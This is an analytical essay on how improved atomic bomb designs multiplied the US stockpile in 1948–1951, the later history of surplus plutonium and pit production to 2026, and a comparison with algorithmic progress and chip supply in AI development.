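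The estimate could still be too low. In January 1949 an official in the production division told the commissioners that stocks of fissile material were well ahead of schedule, despite breakdowns at both sites. But even if Hanford had doubled its output in June 1948, the plutonium on hand would have grown by only about half over the year.

New material therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.4, or perhaps 1.5, so something else must have roughly doubled the number of bombs. A design multiplier of two would explain nearly all of the remaining growth, and one of 1.75 would leave a factor of about 1.2 unexplained. This is good evidence that new production was not the main cause of the tripling, but it doesn't establish that better design was.

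### Stock and flow

Recasting old cores applies a new design to all the accumulated material at once, whereas a new plant adds material only month by month after it opens.

A simplified example starts with 56 bombs and enough new material each year for another 22 of the old design, in line with the estimated growth of 40%. The new design yields 1.75 times as many bombs from the same material. The example assumes that any new plant opens on the first day and that recasting is instant.

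| Policy | Bombs after one year | Bombs after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78 | 168 |
| New design for new material only | 95 | 252 |
| New design for all material | 137 | 294 |
| Old design, twice the output | 101 | 280 |
| Old design, eight times the output | 235 | 952 |

Recasting gains 42 bombs at the outset and no more after that. A country that doubled its plant output instead would need seven and a half years to catch up with one that recast its cores, while a country that raised output eightfold would need less than four months. Better design is therefore most valuable to a country with a large stock and slow production, as the United States had in 1948.

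The example also shows how much recasting matters to the explanation. If the Commission had used the new design only for new material, it would have had 95 bombs after a year. Recasting everything would have brought the total to 137, still short of 169.

The Commission meant to modernise its existing weapons as well as build new ones. Early in 1949 the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the armed forces, suggested the most worthwhile ways to do so. It is unclear how many old cores had been remade by June. Remaking them would have taken weapons out of service for a time.

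The new bomb, the Mark 4, entered the stockpile only in March 1949, three months before the count of 169. This is weaker evidence against a contribution from the new cores than it seems, because the cores could have entered the stockpile before the Mark 4. Los Alamos had tested them in modified versions of the older bomb.

The Sandstone tests could also have led the Commission to put idle material into weapons. By June 1948 Oak Ridge had accumulated enough uranium for about 36 Hiroshima-type bombs, but the government had built few of them. An efficient uranium core gave the Commission a good reason to use that reserve. Comparing the material in old and new bombs would miss this gain, because much of the uranium had not been in a bomb before. The gain might account for some or all of the remaining factor of 1.2.

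### Other reasons for the growth

The stockpile apparently grew more than fourfold in the year before Sandstone could affect it, from 13 weapons in June 1947 to 56 in June 1948, while the fissile material on hand grew by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.6. Composite cores may explain some of the difference. But levitated cores had barely entered the stockpile, so the number of bombs could rise rapidly without the designs tested at Sandstone.

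Much of that earlier growth probably came from easing the shortage of other bomb parts. In April 1947 the country probably had parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled. Even if all 50 cores in the January 1948 stockpile had been all-plutonium, they would have held about 310 of the roughly 350 kilograms of plutonium available by the same estimate. Most of the cores were composite, so more plutonium was left over than these figures suggest. Some of this must have been in process or lost in manufacture, but plutonium was evidently not the only limit on the stockpile.

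Assembly capacity kept growing after Sandstone. Hewlett and Duncan report that employment at Sandia, the laboratory that turned cores and components into usable weapons, rose from 320 to 700 in seven months. The Mark 4 was designed for assembly lines, whereas specialists had put the earlier bombs together by hand. This also improved the design, but it saved labour rather than fissile material, so it doesn't belong in the design multiplier.

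In the spring of 1949, Mervin Kelly, a senior engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, inspected Sandia for the Commission and found that much of its work was still amateurish. He thought a good industrial contractor could bring it up to the standard of Los Alamos within a year. The stockpile tripled while Sandia, which assembled the weapons, was expanding and learning, so a good deal of the growth may be due to Sandia.

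Polonium was another constraint, because a larger stockpile needed more of it every year to replace what had decayed. At the time of Sandstone the country had 63 polonium components, barely more than its number of bombs. Hanford's reactors made both polonium and plutonium, and making more of one could mean making less of the other. The third reactor and the new designs, which needed less polonium, both eased the shortage, so the contributions of production and design can't be cleanly separated here.

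The stockpile counts are also uncertain. Other figures put the mid-1948 stockpile at about 50 rather than 56, which would raise the year's growth factor from 3.0 to 3.4. A count may refer to cores, complete sets of parts or assembled bombs, and these totals could differ considerably when parts were scarce. Official warhead counts now exist, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* notes, but even a better count wouldn't show how much fissile material each warhead contained.

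### Dividing the credit

The causes multiply one another, so their contributions are easier to compare as doublings. An increase from 56 to 169 is about 1.6 doublings, of which new material supplied about 0.5. How to divide the rest depends on what the Commission did with the new designs.

| Assumption about design | Share from new material | Share from design | Share from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
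| Multiplier of 1.75, new material only | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Multiplier of 1.75, all material | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Design explains everything except new material | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The middle row is a reasonable central guess, but it generously assumes that the 75% was a gain in number and that the Commission recast its whole stock within a year. The bottom row is an upper limit because it attributes none of the growth to assembly or polonium. Design's share could be below the top row's 18% if the Commission used most of the gain to make stronger bombs. Design was probably a major cause of the first year's growth, but the evidence does not show that it tripled the stockpile.

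### New plants overtake design

The balance between design and material production had changed by 1951. Hansen puts plutonium output in May of that year at 12 times the 1947 level, and uranium-235 output at eight times. The next table applies those increases to the estimated 1947 rates of nine kilograms of plutonium and 70 kilograms of uranium-235 a month. It shows how many bombs a month the material could supply, using the two 1945 designs as the baseline and a multiplier of 1.75 for the new ones.

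| | 1945 designs | Designs 1.75 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 output | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| May 1951 output | 26 | 46 |

Greater production raises the rate about tenfold, or 3.4 doublings, and better design adds 0.8. The table probably understates the total gain from design since 1945, because composite cores had already improved on the wartime bombs. But even if design had tripled the number of bombs from each kilogram, it would have contributed 1.6 doublings, less than half as much as greater production.

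Over the four years from 1947, plutonium output grew by an average of nearly 90% a year and uranium-235 output by about 70%. At that pace, a design multiplier of 1.75 was equivalent to roughly one year of production growth. Growth was uneven and much of it came late, so the extra bombs were especially valuable in 1948 and 1949, before the new capacity existed.

Research also contributed to the growth in production. K-29, the planned addition at Oak Ridge, had better compressors, better barriers and a simpler layout, and would extract more uranium-235 from the same raw material at a lower cost per gram than the original plant. Robert Bacher, the wartime head of Los Alamos's G Division and by then a commissioner, suggested increasing plutonium output by changing how Hanford ran its existing reactors. Not all of the twelvefold and eightfold increases came from building more of the same plant,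 so comparing design with production does not fully separate the effects of research from those of construction.

### Whether design replaced the plants

The new cores saved less time over new construction than might be expected. Truman authorised Sandstone in June 1947, and the first Mark 4 entered the stockpile 21 months later. The Commission decided to build new reactors at Hanford in October 1947 and expected H to be ready in the summer of 1949, after about the same interval. Design had a head start because Los Alamos had been working on levitation since 1945. The improved cores could also go into older bombs before the Mark 4 was ready. The commissioners approved K-29 in March 1949 and expected production to begin about 27 months later, a longer wait than for either the Mark 4 or H.

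The Sandstone tests cost about $20 million, less than a tenth of the $230 million or more that the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, estimated in June 1949 for another enrichment plant and a water supply for one of the new reactors. The $20 million leaves out years of work at Los Alamos, and a plant keeps producing long after the government has paid for it. But the tests were a bargain even if they increased the number of bombs by only a quarter.

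More efficient designs also saved uranium ore, which new plants needed. The Belgian Congo was supplying about 2,000 tons of uranium concentrate a year at $3.40 a pound, but the Commission expected the mine to run out by the end of 1952. Concentrate from American deposits would cost at least $20 a pound. A design with a multiplier of 1.75 would need 43% less ore per bomb, and each ton saved would become more valuable as cheap ore ran out.

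By January 1949 the Commission could exceed the armed forces' 1947 schedule with its existing capacity. This was a clear case of substitution, because meeting a fixed demand for bombs took less material than planners had expected. If the armed forces had kept to that schedule, improved designs might have made some of the new plants unnecessary.

The demand also rose. The Military Liaison Committee responded to the Commission's draft letter by calling for the requirement to be "substantially increased and extended". Nichols was already willing to plan for thousands of weapons rather than hundreds. He and William Webster, the committee's new chairman, openly based their requirements on how much the Commission could produce. In May 1949, they toured the plants to learn how much existing facilities could make at most and how much various expansions would add. Later that month, Webster sent the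 Commission a request that its existing and planned plants could not meet.

The Commission had been studying an enlargement of Oak Ridge since 1947, and Sandstone strengthened the case for it. With an efficient uranium core, each kilogram from Oak Ridge could supply more bombs, which made a larger enrichment plant a better investment than it had been when expansion plans centred on Hanford. The commissioners approved K-29 ten months after Zebra, and Webster and Nichols were soon discussing another addition, K-31.

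Lilienthal objected that the military was ordering atomic weapons like mess kits or rifles, without explaining how many its war plans required. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, believed the country could never have enough of them. An official who agreed with McMahon would see no reason to cancel a plant when designs improved, because every kilogram the plant produced would now make more bombs. The better cores kept the stockpile growing during the two or three years before the large new plants opened, and then allowed more bombs to be made from the material those plants produced.

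## From scarce material to surplus plutonium, 1951–2026

In the early 1950s the United States greatly increased its supply of fissile material and, at almost the same time, learned to use it much more efficiently. By 1955 it had thirteen reactors making plutonium, up from three in 1948, and had added new enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio to those at Oak Ridge. Designers learned to use fusion to raise a bomb's yield without adding fissile material.

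### What fusion added

On 25 May 1951 the United States tested the first boosted weapon, a fission bomb containing a little fusion fuel. The test, called Item, released the energy of 45,500 tons of TNT, nearly twice what a similar bomb would have released without the fusion fuel. This gain in yield was slightly larger than the 75% gain that secondary accounts usually credit to the Sandstone cores.

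Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, had a much larger effect. The first full-scale test, Mike, released the equivalent of 10.4 million tons of TNT on 1 November 1952, about 500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. The ceiling on yield per kilogram of fissile material no longer applied to these weapons.

The government later declassified its production totals, about 103 tonnes of plutonium from its own reactors and 1,045 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. It also declassified the size of the stockpile, which peaked at 31,255 warheads in the late 1960s, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads. The table compares the actual stockpile with the number of bombs the country could have built using the two 1945 designs and all the fissile material it ever made.

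| | Weapons | Total yield (millions of tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| All the material, in 1945 designs | about 33,000 | about 600 |
| Actual peaks | 31,255 (1967) | about 20,500 (1960) |

The design multiplier by yield was therefore at least 34. The true figure was higher because the top row includes material made decades after 1960 and uranium used to fuel submarines rather than make bombs.

The old designs could eventually have supplied slightly more weapons than the United States ever had at once. But most of those weapons would have been useless to the armed forces of the 1960s, because a Nagasaki-type bomb weighed more than four tonnes and would not have fitted on most missiles. After the early 1950s, better design made American weapons more powerful and compact, while the number the country could build depended mainly on how much material its plants had made.

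Total yield fell after 1960, while the number of warheads rose for another seven years. This happened because the armed forces, which by then had enough yield, retired some of their largest bombs and bought many smaller weapons.

### Did efficiency raise demand?

The United States had perhaps 570 kilograms of plutonium in mid-1949 and went on to make about 180 times as much, even though getting more from each kilogram could have let it make do with less.

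Economists call this kind of response a rebound. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because cheaper power attracted new customers. Similarly, if a new design halves the material in each weapon, total use of material falls only if the government wants fewer than twice as many weapons as before. If it wants three times as many, it needs 50 percent more material.

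Cheaper and lighter weapons found new uses. The Mark 7 bomb, in service from 1952, was light enough for fighter-bombers, and the armed forces soon had nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles, short-range rockets and depth charges. In 1953 President Eisenhower adopted a policy of relying more on nuclear weapons, partly because they cost less than the troops and tanks they would replace. Military planners, who based their requirements on what the plants could produce, also tended to ask for more bombs as designs improved.

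But world events would have increased demand even if designs had not improved. President Truman approved three large expansions of production. The first came in October 1949, weeks after he announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the others in October 1950 and January 1952, during the Korean War. These dates fit the crises better than they fit any advance in design. They are not conclusive, because three months before the Soviet test the military had already requested more bombs than the plants could supply.

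Some of the new uses did not depend on using fissile material efficiently. The first atomic artillery shell, which the Army fired in Nevada on 25 May 1953, was a gun-type weapon with a yield of 15,000 tons. The gun method had always wasted uranium, but it suited a shell, and by 1953 the country had enough uranium to accept the waste.

The later fall in demand is better evidence that strategy mattered more. In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the government would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and close four plutonium reactors. By 2023 the stockpile had fallen to 3,748 warheads, about 88% below its peak. Designers still knew how to make efficient weapons, so if low cost had been enough to sustain demand, the stockpile would not have shrunk so far.

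Strategy probably determined the timing and rough size of the build-up, while better design expanded the kinds of weapon it could include. Efficiency also affected demand, but less than strategy did. With the 1945 designs, a government that wanted 20,000 megatons of yield would have needed more than thirty times as much fissile material as the country ever made, and it would surely have settled for less yield.

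The United States also stretched its supply by reusing material from retired warheads in new ones. It built more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War, according to *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That is more than twice as many as it ever had at one time.

### The Soviet and British programmes

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, with a yield of about 22,000 tons. It was a copy of the Nagasaki design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence from Los Alamos. Soviet physicists believed they could design a better bomb, but the country had enough plutonium for only one, and a failed test would have used up the whole supply. Its leaders therefore preferred a design they knew had worked. Groves had made much the same choice in July 1945.

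Improved cores followed two years later. A test on 24 September 1951 released about 38,000 tons and another on 18 October about 42,000, or 1.7 and 1.9 times the yield of the first bomb. Higher yield does not necessarily mean higher efficiency, as the American Yoke test had shown. Still, both countries began with a cautious design while material was scarcest, and improved it once the plants were running and a failure would matter less.

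Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, with a yield of 25,000 tons. Britain had much less plutonium than either of the larger powers, and this shaped its next tests, two explosions of 10,000 and 8,000 tons in the Australian desert in October 1953. Their main purpose was to find out how much plutonium-240 a bomb could tolerate. Britain was planning reactors that would produce electricity as well as plutonium, and their plutonium would contain more of this unwanted isotope. As with implosion in 1944, the aim was to make more of the available material usable.

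Unlike the other two, Britain could also trade for material. Under a 1958 agreement, it sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and some tritium, a form of hydrogen used in boosting. Because the United States had enriched uranium to spare, Britain did not have to build more enrichment capacity.

### Estimating an arsenal from outside

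Outside analysts who estimate how many weapons a country could have usually start with its fissile material. They can use a reactor's size and how long it has run to estimate how much plutonium it has made. They then divide the total by the amount they think each weapon needs. That amount depends on the skill of designers whose work is secret.

A country with 100 kilograms of plutonium has enough for 16 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, or 32 if its designers have learned to use half as much in each. Better intelligence about the reactor does not narrow that range. A nuclear test helps only a little, because it reveals the yield but not how much plutonium the bomb contained. Analysts must also guess how much plutonium is still in processing, lost as waste or held in reserve.

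The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The official values are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The plutonium figure is higher than the 6.2 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb partly because it allows for losses in manufacture.

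Critics have long argued that these values are too high. In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called for much lower ones because a country with capable designers would need less material. Defenders reply that the values are a guide for planning inspections and were never meant as the minimum for a bomb. Lower values would also require more frequent and more expensive inspections. The critics have the stronger technical argument, since design has clearly improved since 1945. But whether the agency should change its values depends on how much the additional inspections would improve detection.

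### Surplus plutonium

The end of the Cold War left the United States with far more plutonium than its remaining warheads needed. According to CSIS, over 60 tonnes had been declared surplus as of the government's last report in 2012. Hanford would have taken more than 800 years to produce that much at its early summer 1945 rate.

Surplus plutonium has proved difficult to get rid of. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to cut their stocks of weapons plutonium, including 34 tonnes of the American surplus. The United States planned to turn its share into power-station fuel at Savannah River, in South Carolina, but abandoned the plan because of the cost. It then chose to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico, for an estimated $20 billion. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to most of that work, and Russia withdrew from the agreement that October.

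The government now wants private companies to use some of the surplus in reactors and has offered industry 19.7 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026). Talks with the five companies began on 27 May 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) described the plutonium as a "Cold War legacy" that could become an energy asset. The companies would pay for the plants that process it.

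Opponents worry about theft and the example the plan would set for other countries. The 19.7 tonnes amount to nearly 2,500 significant quantities, so even a very small error in accounting for the material would matter. In September 2026 three parties sent the government a letter demanding a public environmental review, according to the South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). Some members of Congress have also objected to the cost, which they put at $49 billion, compared with $20 billion for burial.

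Others fear that the plan would take plutonium the weapons programme might want. CSIS cites press reports that officials were struggling to find enough surplus and that about a fifth of the plutonium might come from weapon cores. It expects the two programmes to compete even more for workers and for the few buildings that can handle plutonium safely.

### Too few new cores

Those buildings are now the main limit on making new cores. During the Cold War, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made hundreds a year. Production stopped in 1989, the year the FBI raided the plant, and the country has had no core factory since. NNSA (2023) counted about 30 stockpile-quality cores that Los Alamos had made since 2000.

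Congress has set minimum numbers for each year, which the U.S. Code's *Plutonium pit production capacity* lists.

| Year | New cores required | Publicly known output |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | classified |
| 2026 | 30 | classified |
| 2030 | 80 | – |

The 2024 figure is for the fiscal year, which ended that September. It comes from *House passes requirement to build more than 200 plutonium nuclear warhead cores* (2026), a press release from the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group that opposes the programme. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether production had met the legal requirement, an NNSA spokesman declined to answer because the information was classified.

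Official remarks suggest that it has fallen short since then too. ExchangeMonitor reported that early in 2026 the director of Los Alamos described the laboratory as ahead of schedule, but that schedule reaches 30 cores a year in 2028, two years after the legal deadline. According to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress in April 2026 that production had "just begun". NNSA had conceded in 2023 that it would not reach 80 a year by 2030.

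There is ample plutonium for the new cores. Even if each held as much as the Nagasaki bomb, making 80 a year would use about half a tonne, and the declared surplus alone would last more than a century. The shortfall comes from the difficulty of turning the metal into cores that meet modern standards of quality and safety. In 2011 workers at Los Alamos placed plutonium rods dangerously close together for a photograph, and the plutonium building later closed for several years. More recently the laboratory has had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium.

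The United States had 50 cores by January 1948, made under conditions that no laboratory would accept today. Comparing that output with current production is unfair to the present workforce, but it shows that the rate of production now depends little on the supply of material.

NNSA plans to make 30 cores a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River. The Savannah River plant is expected to be finished in September 2035, according to a government audit described in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026). In October 2026 the agency set the budget for the plant's main building alone at $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly two thirds of what the Manhattan Project spent through the end of 1945. Most of the wartime money went on making fissile material, whereas the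 new plant will only shape existing material.

With Savannah River nine years away, the agency is asking more of Los Alamos. A February 2026 memo set a goal of 60 cores a year by the end of 2028, with the ability to reach 100. Salem (2026) reported in *Williams* that in August the head of NNSA spoke of 100 cores by December 2028. These targets are ambitious, since the laboratory's last published annual output was one core.

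Congress appears divided over how much capacity to make plutonium cores the country needs. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring the capacity to make at least 180 cores a year by 2050, but the Senate's version did not include this requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (Liang, 2026) reports that John Kennedy, the Republican senator who chairs the subcommittee that funds the programme, had asked at a hearing in April whether the country needed two plants at all.

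How soon the country needs new cores depends largely on how well the old ones, now about 37 to 48 years old, are ageing. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded that most cores in the stockpile would last more than 100 years. In its latest study, whose summary NNSA released in August 2026, JASON again found that the plutonium is ageing slowly and poses no imminent risk to the stockpile. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that these findings do not justify making 80 cores a year and that the rush could encourage an arms race.

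JASON nevertheless recommended restoring the ability to make cores, in case ageing causes trouble later. NNSA similarly argues that new nuclear facilities take so long to build that work must start well before anyone needs them, and Savannah River's schedule supports this. That is a reason to start early, but not to build at the largest scale proposed. Judging by JASON's evidence, the United States has time to find out how many new cores it needs.

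## Better AI software as a substitute for chips, 2012–2026

AI developers can buy more of a scarce physical input or learn to get more from what they have, much as the Atomic Energy Commission could in 1947. The input is compute, the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates in *Data Insights* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

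Algorithmic progress is the counterpart of better weapon design. It means improvements in AI software that allow the same performance with less compute. Most estimates of it also include better training data, because training on cleaner or more useful text reduces the compute needed.

### How to measure progress in software

Researchers measure how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance as the years pass. In 2012 AlexNet set the standard for recognising images. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that by 2019 newer methods could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. The factor of 44 is a design multiplier, with performance in place of the number of weapons.

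Many estimates are stated as a halving time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it halves 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times a year, so efficiency improves each year by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8. A training run that needed 1,000 chips would need about 350 a year later and 125 after two years.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models, the systems behind chatbots, to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scoring each on how well it predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted an equation that predicts the score from a model's size, the amount of text it learned from and its date, and counted the improvement explained by the date as software progress. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent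 to efficiency gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times per year. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance over the same period.

Their method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the equation can attribute the effects of compute to software, or the reverse. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, later conceded that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

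### Newer estimates

Later estimates use different methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the falling price of using AI models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. This measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes the result as about 3 times a year, alongside a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 by comparing training compute with the length of the tasks that models can complete.

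Estimates are much higher when they track the least training compute needed to reach each level of ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each level and averages the slopes, using subjective weights. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That rate would imply a gain of more than 200 million times if it continued for a year.

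Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, though he warns that his guess might change from one day to the next. He includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. The older estimates mostly miss these stages. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that, on at least some tests, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

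The table also includes two experimental estimates, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | New small training runs with methods and data of 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 | 2.1 | – |
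| Ho and colleagues | 231 published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of using openly available models | 3 | – |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Length of tasks that models can complete | 3.5 | – |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 60 | – |

These figures measure different things, so their average would mean little. Developers catching up with a level others have already reached improve faster than the leaders do, because they can copy. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would exaggerate progress. A gain of about 3 times a year is a reasonable estimate for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. A higher figure is plausible for training as a whole, though the evidence for 10 times a year is much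 weaker.

### Gains that depend on scale

Estimates from published models measure how fast software improved but don't identify which improvements mattered. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

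They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to even an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which developers adopted after 2022, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6, for a combined reduction of about 3,360 times.

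The total gain was far lower at small scale. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, around a millionth of the 2023 level, might have gained only a factor of 20 from all this progress, compared with a factor of about 32 from ten years of ordinary improvement in computer chips.

Better AI software helps large developers proportionally more than small ones, whereas a bomb design that halves the plutonium in each core doubles the number of bombs from either ten kilograms or ten tonnes. If a small developer and one at the 2023 frontier both switch from 2012 software to that of 2023, the small one gets results that would once have taken 20 times its compute, and the large one gets results that would have taken 3,360 times its own, so the ratio between their effective compute grows 168-fold.

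Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when each makes the other more useful. Software whose benefits grow with scale is closer to a complement. A laboratory that could not buy more chips after 2012 would have missed most of the Transformer's value, however well it understood the idea. It might not have recognised that value, because the Transformer's advantage looks modest in a small test. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Only experiments with a lot of compute can show which ideas work at large scale.

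Scale also makes the yearly rate ambiguous. Suppose developers add one technique that makes Transformers twice as efficient at any size, then train larger models each year. Their software appears to improve by 63% a year compared with the LSTM, because the Transformer's lead grows with scale, but after the first step it does not improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Some of the progress attributed to invention in the historical estimates may therefore come from spending more on chips.

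The weak point in this argument is the extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while some models of 2023 had many thousands of times more. Epoch AI points out that the projection covers about five orders of magnitude. Using an earlier version of the results, it also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the end point, since projecting to about eight times as much compute gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The claim that the Transformer's lead grows with scale is fairly well supported, but the factor of 352 is extrapolated rather than measured.

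### The part played by data

Better training data may be a truer substitute for chips. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it accounts for most of the gains attributed to algorithms. Patel and Han tested a version of this claim. They took a published training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with the combinations, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

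At Patel and Han's largest compute budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the two. That is an average factor of 1.57 a year, the lowest figure in the table. Patel and Han expected a low result because their runs were too small to show gains that appear at scale and they tested no text written by other AI models.

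A small developer can download a cleaner collection of text as easily as a large one, and may benefit more. Patel and Han think small models gain most from careful filtering, while large ones can absorb text of mixed quality. By contrast, they think better methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing the failures that occur as models and clusters of chips grow. Their experiment measures only savings at a fixed small scale, so it captures almost none of that benefit.

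Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends on scale. He thought better data was the more likely cause.

### Software gains and the supply of chips

The supply of chips has grown at a similar pace to software. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown at a rate of about sixfold a year.

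That figure describes new supply, like Hanford's monthly output of plutonium. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the total stock of computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Over the same year, capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. This measure also counts memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is in use. Counting only arithmetic operations therefore understates how much more useful the hardware has become.

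The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that these runs have grown about 5 times a year since 2020, while total chip capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Leading developers must have been using a larger share of the world's chips for single runs or making the runs longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

The next table divides a year's growth between software and chips, measured in doublings, as for the stockpile of 1949. It uses a growth factor of 2.6 for chip capacity, or 1.4 doublings.

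| Software gain per year | Doublings from software | Software's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 0.7 | 32% |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 53% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 71% |

On the middle estimates, software and chips contribute about equally. This split assumes the two are independent, but the evidence on scale suggests they are not. Every software figure in the table except the first is either based on years when developers were also using much more compute or projected to that scale. None of these figures shows how fast software would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

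### Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have come closest to testing what software can do when chips are scarce. American export controls bar them from buying the most advanced chips, and China's own industry makes far fewer and weaker chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia.

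Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate the site's power supply, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that its capacity equals that of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of 3% to 12%. The comparison covers two sites rather than two countries, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese centres likely to match this one.

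DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, became the best-known example of getting strong results from less compute in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek had developed a way to store less data while a model runs and a form of trial-and-error training that needs less compute. A shortage of chips probably encouraged this work. A laboratory with few chips has more to gain from a risky idea that saves compute, and it loses less if a small training run fails.

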